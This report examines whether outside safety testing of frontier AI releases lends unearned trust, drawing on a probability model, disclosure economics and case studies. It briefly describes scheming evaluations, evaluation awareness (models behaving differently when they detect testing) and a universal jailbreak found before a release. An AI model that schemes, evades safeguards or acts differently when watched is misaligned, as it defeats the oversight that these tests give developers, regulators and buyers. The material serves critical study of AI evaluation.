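# Outside safety work and unearned legitimacy for frontier AI releases

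## What is outside safety work, and when is the trust it brings unearned?

Outside safety work is testing, review and research on an AI company's models or practices by organizations that are not part of the company. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies run their own safety tests, but they also invite outsiders in and cite their work when releasing a model. Supporters see this as the beginning of independent oversight. Critics call some of it safety-washing, which means presenting work or products as safer, or more carefully checked, than the facts support. Whether the critics are right depends on what the outsiders did and what other people concluded from it.

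### The parties

Developers openly want outside safety work to build trust. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists one aim as to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also expects that outside assessments can help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". Taking part is largely voluntary, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out.

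The best-known private evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help. TIME reported in 2024 that its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing such tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* comes with a list of 15 evaluations dated between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve are labelled "partnership". The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, investigates behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and builds tools that help others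 do the same.

Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building a testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both have tested models before release and that developers fixed some of the problems they found. The paper argues for much stronger outside checks, and several of its more than forty authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce.

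Evaluators test models for different reasons, and not all of them aim to reassure the public. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists independent verification of company claims as one purpose of outside testing, alongside helping developers improve their safeguards, advancing the science of evaluation and keeping governments informed. METR has described the science of evaluation as its top priority. A test can therefore achieve what the evaluator wanted, such as trying out a new method, and still give a prospective buyer very little useful information.

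The audiences for outside safety work are more varied than the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers. The press is also an audience, and it reports outside testing to the others. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. If anyone weighs the safety evidence for these people, it is likely to be a purchasing manager at one of those companies. Lawmakers have a different interest. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and their legislators are still learning about the pitfalls.

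### Forms of involvement

The most familiar form is pre-deployment testing, in which outside evaluators run their own tests on a model before its public release. They often test a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training. The AI Security Institute uses automated question sets, tasks in which a model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, open-ended probing by experts, and studies that compare people using an AI model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarizes its work for the July 2026 release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That work covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with earlier checkpoints.

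An outside organization can also review a developer's own risk report, mainly by judging the developer's evidence and reasoning. METR (2026), for example, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Such reviews can be quite narrow. METR also reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and noted that both the report and the review made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI sought the same kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It asked outsiders to critique its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training, on the grounds that few organizations outside the major laboratories could repeat the experiments.

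A few exercises examine the company itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR did not tie the exercise to a particular release.

Joint research is less closely tied to any product. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists work in which Apollo and OpenAI stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training and studied how models behave when they recognize that they are being tested. The findings are about a method or a kind of behaviour, and they may hold for models the partners never examined or fail to hold for the one now on sale.

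Developers also support outside research with model access or compute credits, which let researchers use their models for free up to some amount. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model usage. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation in money or credits, which some decline, and says payment doesn't depend on the result. A developer can name a recipient of credits as a partner, although granting credits provides no evidence about a model's safety.

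In the newest form, the embedded assessment, an evaluator's staff work inside the developer for a set period with access to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations in November 2026.

### Tests, audits and endorsements

Most readers who learn of outside work do so from a system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, surveyed the companies about their practices, OpenAI replied that outside testers add "an additional layer of validation for key risks", and that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". "Validation" is a strong word for what may be a single test, and much of the dispute over safety-washing is about words like this.

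A test shows whether a particular version of a model managed certain tasks, given the tools it had and the effort the testers put in. A test can show this without having a pass mark.

An audit is more demanding. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The auditor therefore needs something definite to check against and enough access to reach a conclusion. The German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* emphasizes who sets the standard. It calls a review against a firm's own goals an assessment, which is less rigorous than an audit against standards set by a third party. Audits can also cover a company's practices and its staff's conduct as well as the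 model, according to a discussion on Lawfare.

An endorsement is a public judgement that a product or a company deserves trust. Neither a test nor an audit implies one, since a test may find serious problems and an auditor may refuse a clean opinion. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations.

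These distinctions are less clear in practice. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably so often that the words risk losing their meaning. Even specialists have trouble applying the terms. Brundage and colleagues state that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, but they also count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that it is yet time to talk about auditing. She argues that companies make few structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. If she is right, much of what is now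 called auditing could not qualify as auditing, however much access the evaluators had.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which critics of industry use to describe companies misleading people about how environmentally friendly they are. The classic example is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels. Jay Westerveld, who coined "greenwashing", concluded that the real aim of such gestures was often profit, since the hotel saves on laundry.

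Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, brought the comparison to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He opened with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California on which the oil company Chevron reportedly spent little, while it spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted money and attention, more people would have reason to overstate how much their projects helped with alignment, and he proposed the word "safetywashing" to make the habit easier to notice. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had already been using the word in 2018.

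A second forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, went into more detail in January 2023. It defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that a company gives safety high priority, when this is not so. A company might set up a safety team and feature it in the media without giving it much power. The post lists four harms: people become confused about what matters; they work for or fund companies whose effects they would object to; they feel a false sense of security; and the company loses its incentive to improve, because it already has the approval that real improvement would have earned. The last harm is probably the most important for outside safety work, since it would occur even if every individual test were sound.

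Both posts are about what companies themselves do and say. They hardly mention outside evaluators, except that *Beware safety-washing* recommends external validation as a remedy and cautions that companies might game it. The idea that external validation could itself become a means of washing comes from the literature on auditing. The German Marshall Fund paper uses the term "audit-washing" for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance and lets the audited company claim credit without doing the work. One of its cases is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors were independent and their final report was scathing, but nothing obliged Facebook to act on it, and the company announced that it would not make every change they called for. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) wrote that internal auditing "easily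 becomes safety-washing" and that external auditing is better but needs credible standards. In the neighbouring field of testing algorithms for bias, the 2026 essay *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes the harsher claim that such audits serve mainly to legitimate the systems they examine.

People who use the word "safety-washing" are not always accusing someone of lying. Scholl thought that the towel notices probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. *Beware safety-washing* cites a classification of those who "wash" their AI ethics that ranges from the ignorant, to the well-meaning who exaggerate, to those who spin the truth, to outright liars. Safety-washing is also harder to prove than greenwashing. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about what would make an advanced AI system safe, so work that looks like window-dressing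 to one person may be another's honest research.

### Unearned legitimacy

Unearned legitimacy is the gap between the confidence an audience takes from outside safety work and the confidence that work supports. It is more useful to ask what the audience believes than what motivated the developer. Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks testing whether a model can break into a simulated computer network. The model mostly fails, and the evaluator writes that a more patient tester might have got further. A hospital then buys the model to summarize patient records because it passed independent safety testing. The testing had no bearing on patient records, so it doesn't support the hospital's confidence, even though nobody lied. A security specialist who read the same report might take from it only as much confidence as it supports, so the gap depends on the reader as well as the report.

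Financial auditors have long used the term "expectations gap" for a version of this problem, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor's task is more modest. The German Marshall Fund paper takes a starker example from the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles with a company over privacy violations, it often requires an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, covering a period in which several courts had ruled against its services.

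The argument that outside work lends unearned legitimacy to frontier AI releases has three premises.

Premise 1: The scrutiny was limited, in its access, time, scope or freedom to report.

Premise 2: The audience reads more into the work than it showed.

Premise 3: The excess trust changes something that matters, such as a release, a purchase or a law.

The argument needs all three premises. Thorough scrutiny earns the trust it brings, and a narrow test does no harm to readers who understand how narrow it was. If the first two premises hold without the third, people are mistaken about a model, but their mistake has had no consequences. Even if all three hold, the argument doesn't show that outsiders should refuse to take part. It identifies a downside of taking part, which one would still have to weigh against the benefit of whatever the testing found and fixed.

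The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. Evidence for the first can come from the terms on which evaluators worked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) states that until recently outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, too late to catch problems that arise while a company is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in deeper access, but Brundage and colleagues similarly report that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has.

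The second premise is about what people believe, and the evidence for it is more indirect. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Krywko calls the evaluators "independent auditors", a title that METR had declined for its early work. This shows that the word is used loosely, but not how readers understood it. In a talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen worried that companies can point to red-teaming or auditing as though the name alone were enough, and that the result may be "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

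The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what would have happened if the audience had trusted less. There are reasons to expect an effect. Brundage and colleagues predict that passing a rigorous audit would help a developer win contracts from governments and regulated industries, and would help the buyer show reasonable care if something later went wrong. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that independent verification will become a "trusted signal" on which insurers can base cover for catastrophic risks. Both describe good audits, but a buyer or insurer who cannot tell a good audit from a poor one will reward either. Something similar seems to happen with food. In a marketing firm's survey quoted in *Beware safety-washing*, more than half of consumers said that claims about animal welfare and "natural" production on meat, dairy and egg packaging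 made them more inclined to buy, and many such claims are misleading. However, the survey measured shoppers' intentions, and a company choosing an AI supplier has more to lose and more time to check the supplier's claims.

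## How much should an outside check raise anyone's trust?

An outside check deserves more trust if it was likely to find a problem and if outsiders were likely to hear about any problem it found. Elementary probability shows how the two combine. Economists have studied auditors, rating agencies and product labels for decades and have some evidence on when such verdicts deserve trust.

### A simple model

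The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a new AI model either has a serious hazard or does not. Let q be the chance of a hazard before any outside test, d the chance that the test finds the hazard if there is one, and p the chance that a finding reaches the public. The test raises no false alarms. Outsiders then hear no bad news in two situations. Either there is no hazard, which has probability 1 − q, or there is one and no warning got through, which has probability q(1 − dp). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard after no bad news is

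q(1 − dp) / [q(1 − dp) + 1 − q]

With q at 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Check | d | p | Chance of a hazard after no bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, fully published | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Thorough, restricted publication | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Weak, partly published | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.6% |

In this model, a thorough and fully published check lowers the risk to 1.1%, while the weak check hardly changes it, leaving it at 8.6%. A reader who mistakes the weak check for the thorough one therefore underestimates the risk by 7.5 percentage points, which is the model's measure of unearned legitimacy.

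Publication matters as much as access because d and p enter the formula only as a product. If only 30% of findings would be published, even a perfect test leaves the risk at 7.2%. Keeping the original test (d = 0.9) and raising the chance of publication to 0.9 lowers the risk to 2.1%. An evaluator who wants to inform the public should therefore value the right to publish at least as much as deeper access to the model when bargaining with a developer.

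That last condition matters because a finding that never reaches the public may still reach the developer, who may fix the problem. If the developer fixes every hazard that the thorough test finds but that is not made public, the risk after no bad news is about 1% instead of 7.5%. If it fixes half of them, the risk is 4.3%. A private test can thus make a model much safer, but outsiders can take comfort from this only if they know how often the developer fixes what it learns in private, and they usually have little evidence about that.

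The value of d also depends on which hazard concerns the reader. The hospital in the earlier example cared about errors in patient records, so the hacking test had a d of zero and the hospital's risk estimate stays at 10%. A long list of testers doesn't necessarily help either. Three independent checks, each as weak as the one in the table, lower the risk only to 6.4%, and the reduction is smaller if the same limits on access make them all miss the same things.

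Misreading a check matters more when a serious hazard was more likely to begin with. If q is 30%, the thorough check leaves a risk of 4.1% and the weak one leaves 26.7%, so confusing them misstates the risk by more than 22 percentage points. The same mistake makes little difference for a model that almost certainly has no serious hazard.

### When silence is bad news

So far p has been a fixed number, as if chance decided which findings went undisclosed. In practice a firm often chooses what to disclose, and its audience should allow for that. Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, are the classic sources for the idea that silence should count against a firm that could have disclosed what it knew.

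Milgrom imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is withheld, the buyer should assume that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

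*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, explains how the process works with many sellers. The best seller discloses to stand out. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the best of these has a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain. Economists call this "unraveling". If it worked for frontier AI, unearned legitimacy could not last long. A developer with a thorough outside report would publish it with the conditions of the work, and readers would treat every vaguer statement as a sign of a weak test or a bad result.

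Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the unraveling result, and several look doubtful here. One is that sellers know the quality of their own products. A developer that never tested for some hazard has nothing to disclose, and a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never tested. Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect withholding also fails, because outsiders seldom know which tests took place. Another assumption is that products differ along one agreed scale of quality, but one AI model might be better than another at refusing dangerous requests and worse at staying within its instructions.

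A whole industry can also have a reason to stay quiet about which products are safer. Dranove and Jin note that some cigarette brands may be less harmful than others, but no manufacturer wants to advertise this because it would remind customers that all cigarettes are harmful. An AI company with a relatively safe model could face the same problem if comparing its hazards with a rival's made buyers more nervous about both.

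Audiences are less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that players in a laboratory game disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they had repeated feedback. In another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected that revealing only one would make people suspicious about the other, but it did not. This result seems more relevant to AI, because a system card typically reports on many risks at once, and a reader may not notice which are missing. Players in a laboratory have less at stake than a government choosing a supplier, but they can learn from feedback. Buyers of AI may lack that feedback, since an unreported hazard may take years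 to appear, if it ever does.

If evaluators or the law insist on full publication, a firm may choose to learn less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. In the model above, suppose that an evaluator wins the right to publish everything, and the developer responds by cutting access so that d drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The risk after no bad news is then 7.2% instead of 7.5%. Because access was cut, the public gains almost nothing from the right to publish, and the developer loses findings that it might have acted on.

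### Choosing the test and the tester

Even full publication may not be enough if the party being examined designs the examination. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the full result of the investigation but can choose what kind of investigation to run.

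An investigation that perfectly separated the guilty from the innocent would lead to 30 convictions in every 100 cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result then knows that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough to justify convicting. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although nobody has lied or concealed anything.

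A developer that decides which tests outsiders run has a similar advantage. It can favour tests that a hazardous model would often pass and still publish every result. Strictly speaking, the judge's trust is earned, because the judge understands the investigation and draws the correct conclusion from it. An AI model's buyers are less likely to know how the developer chose the test, so they may well get a poorly chosen test and place too much confidence in it.

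The tester's interests matter too. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed certifiers who learn a product's quality and then decide how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether the product meets some minimum standard, roughly because weak sellers will pay to appear in the same category as strong ones. The certifier can therefore collect a large share of the gains from trade while telling buyers very little. A commercial AI auditor that sold pass marks would have this motive, but METR doesn't, because it accepts no payment for its evaluations.

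*Coarse Grades*, another theoretical paper, argues, however, that pass/fail labels can inform the public more overall than detailed results, because more firms are willing to take part. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, issues such labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential. The argument matters for AI testing while it remains voluntary, but a pass/fail label requires a standard to pass, and AI evaluators mostly lack one.

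Credit ratings are the best-known case in which the choice of rater caused trouble. Companies that issue bonds and other debt products choose and pay the agencies that rate them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes a 2007 e-mail in which an analyst wrote that a structured finance product "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The agencies later downgraded many of these products.

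In their model, an issuer sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication, and can go to another agency if the rating is disappointing. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting, when a mistake is less likely to damage the agency's reputation, and when the issuer is an important customer. Concern for their reputation restrains agencies but doesn't always prevent inflation.

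Selection alone can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. If a product has a serious flaw and three raters each independently have a 30% chance of missing it, an issuer that consults all three and publishes only a favourable verdict has a 66% chance of getting at least one. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this kind of selection often makes two competing agencies worse for the market than one. Lizzeri had found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but the certifiers in his model commit in advance to what they will disclose. The rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model do not, and some investors take their ratings at face value. For AI testing, this suggests that having more evaluators to choose from helps if the rules for publishing are fixed beforehand, and may do harm otherwise.

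Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating, that the law require disclosure of every rating an agency produces, and that regulators oversee the agencies' methods. Paying upfront removes the agency's reason to flatter the client, but the issuer can still shop around, so disclosure has to be automatic too. Upfront payment might also make agencies lazy, since they collect the fee whatever the quality of their work. Telling the audience about the conflict of interest helps less than it might seem to. Research in Dranove and Jin's review found that people discount a biased adviser's advice too little, and that advisers who have admitted their bias may feel free to exaggerate further.

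### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most of this is theory. The strongest experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants choose and pay their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what would happen if the plants didn't choose or pay them.

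The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched these repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

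The old system produced largely fictional reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59% of them above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The fee was also well below the cost of a proper audit, around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the samples.

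Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

These figures fit the simple model quite well. Under the old system, about 44% of readings should have shown a violation. If auditors raised no false alarms, a clean report lowered the chance of a violation only to 34%. Under the new system, a clean report lowered it from about 38% to 8%. This means the combined chance that an auditor would find a violation and report it (dp) rose from about 0.35 to 0.86. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had not hired them.

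The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The bonus for accuracy may have had its own effect, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began. The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and the estimate drops from 0.21 to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants had good reason to react, because the regulator could order a plant to close or cut off its electricity, and often did so to the worst offenders.

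AI developers usually choose who examines them, as firms did under the old Gujarat system. But critics of AI evaluators mostly say that the tests are narrow and that other people exaggerate what they show, not that evaluators invent results, which was the complaint in Gujarat. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could impose penalties, while AI evaluators mostly have neither.

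The central pool and the random assignment could carry over to AI fairly easily if somebody had the authority to impose them. The back-checks are harder. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same saved version of a model, but two honest teams may get different results because one put more effort into elicitation (getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do). A bonus for agreeing with the second team might then reward the wrong people.

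### A certified factory in Karachi

On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, Social Accountability International's own standard for decent and safe workplaces. Three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed nearly 300 workers, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) puts the toll at more than 250. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

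RINA maintains that the audit was sound. It says the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions there appear to have been substantially different by the day of the fire. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, reports that a subcontractor carried out the audit for RINA, and that a man who had worked at the factory for five years recalled management putting up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. These accounts conflict, but on either one the certificate was a poor guide to conditions on an ordinary working day.

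People still relied on such checks. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, said in its defence in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained, and that KiK had placed its orders in good faith. It also mentioned the SA8000 certificate, but that came too late to explain orders KiK had already placed. If any check influenced the company, it was probably the earlier audits. The owners' lawyer also cited the certificate in his clients' defence, according to a New York Times report preserved by News Sniffer.

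A later article on the case, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*, argues that once the factory had its certificate, neither the owners nor KiK had any incentive to make it safer. *Beware safety-washing* warns of the same harm when companies win approval too easily. This explanation is plausible in Karachi, but three weeks is a short time for an incentive to disappear, and the exits may have been just as bad before the certificate.

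Both explanations of the failure have a counterpart in AI. RINA's explanation is that the factory changed after the inspection. Similarly, a developer may release a different version of a model from the one an outside evaluator tested, or later give the tested version new tools. The worker's explanation is that the factory looked different when inspectors were there. Some AI models recognize that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In one way this is worse than the factory case, because a factory manager has to arrange the deception and might be caught by a surprise visit, while a model could change its behavior without anyone at the company knowing.

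In other respects the factory was a simpler case. The standard was definite, and a competent inspector on a surprise visit could have checked the exits in an afternoon. RINA also issued a certificate explicitly assuring that the factory met the standard. Most outside evaluators of AI give no such assurance, and the AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot serve as one.

### Facebook and the 2020 election

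The work in Karachi was poor, or at best soon out of date. Meta's partnership with academics to study the 2020 US election raises a different problem, because the research was good.

Seventeen outside academics worked with Meta's own researchers on large experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from the company. Joshua Tucker, who co-chaired the group, told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was crucial to their independence. Several of the researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta provided nearly all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research. Some of the co-authors, however, were Meta employees. The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the work throughout and was free to comment on it publicly.

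Meta announced the first four papers in July 2023, in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, and said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". The observer judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission", meaning that the academics could work freely because Meta allowed them to. He told Tech Policy Press why he did not consider the arrangement a model for future collaborations.

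The papers reported that changing people's feeds during the election had not reduced political polarization. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote in a company post that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics who had done the work disagreed with how the company presented it, according to another article in Tech Policy Press. An experiment that changes some people's feeds for a while can show what that change does, but it cannot easily show what years of social media have done to a whole country. In the simple model, the studies had a high d for the first question and a much lower d for the second, and readers of Clegg's post might have applied the high d to both.

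This is probably the closest of the three cases to outside testing of frontier AI. Access was voluntary, Meta's staff took part, and Meta had its own platform for explaining the results. The case doesn't show how many people Meta persuaded, but it suggests that a company can gain unearned legitimacy even when the researchers are honest, the data is generous and the results are published in full, if most people learn what the research means from the company.

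The academics had more time than AI evaluators do. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published another paper from the project in May 2025, more than four years after the election. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies, and that regulators should therefore compel companies to measure and disclose the effects of their own platforms. AI models change even faster, so an evaluator as careful as the Meta researchers would finish long after the developer had withdrawn the model.

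## How much access and time do outside testers get?

Since 2024, developers have given outside testers deeper access to their models but seldom much more time. Each limit on testers lowers the chance that a test finds a hazard (d) in a different way, so removing one limit often leaves the others in place.

### From almost no access to a few weeks

A survey of developers' public statements in 2024 found only one recent case of a company giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release. Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Security Institute minimal access to a model. METR seemed to have had no special access since its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety believed it regularly tested unreleased models. The survey did not count red-teaming, in which individual experts might each spend about ten hours looking for bad behaviour. A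 proper evaluation uses tests that specialists may have spent 10,000 hours developing.

Access became more common later that year, but it was brief. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model did no better on METR's tests than the best public model. But METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because small changes to the software around it had raised its scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

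The same difficulty came up with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it did the evaluation in "a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. The work took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR's report. Both are longer than most evaluators had with other models around that time.

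The table draws on a list that miclchen compiled with Claude for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, checking some of the entries. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
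| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. Only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release, came close. The list covers only disclosed periods, so it can't establish a trend. But in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

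### What a limited test can miss

Short testing periods reduce the number of attempts a tester can make. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts at a task. A tester who makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. Axios reported that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on usage. A week of access may therefore allow much less than a week of testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

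The version of the model that testers get matters as much as the time they have, because a developer may change the product in response to their findings. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards across many different requests, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not verify the final configuration. The test probably made the product safer, but it gave the public little independent evidence about the safeguards that OpenAI released. Starting earlier would not by itself solve this, because a model can change a good deal in 20 business days.

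Safeguards make it hard to test what a model could do if someone got past them. When a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, testers cannot tell from the refusal whether it knows how to do it. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers the models it intends for the public, and it provides versions with fewer safeguards when an evaluation requires them. Its cybersecurity and biology testers have worked both with and without the safeguards. They need both because a test without safeguards measures how dangerous the model could be if they failed, but cannot show whether they work.

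Testers may not see everything a model can do, even when they get a version without safeguards. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on data the tester chooses, can bring out abilities or tendencies that ordinary questions don't. Testers who can't fine-tune a model therefore have a less reliable idea of the most it can do. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss. Testers also benefit from seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, because they can then estimate how likely a rare answer is without collecting thousands of samples.

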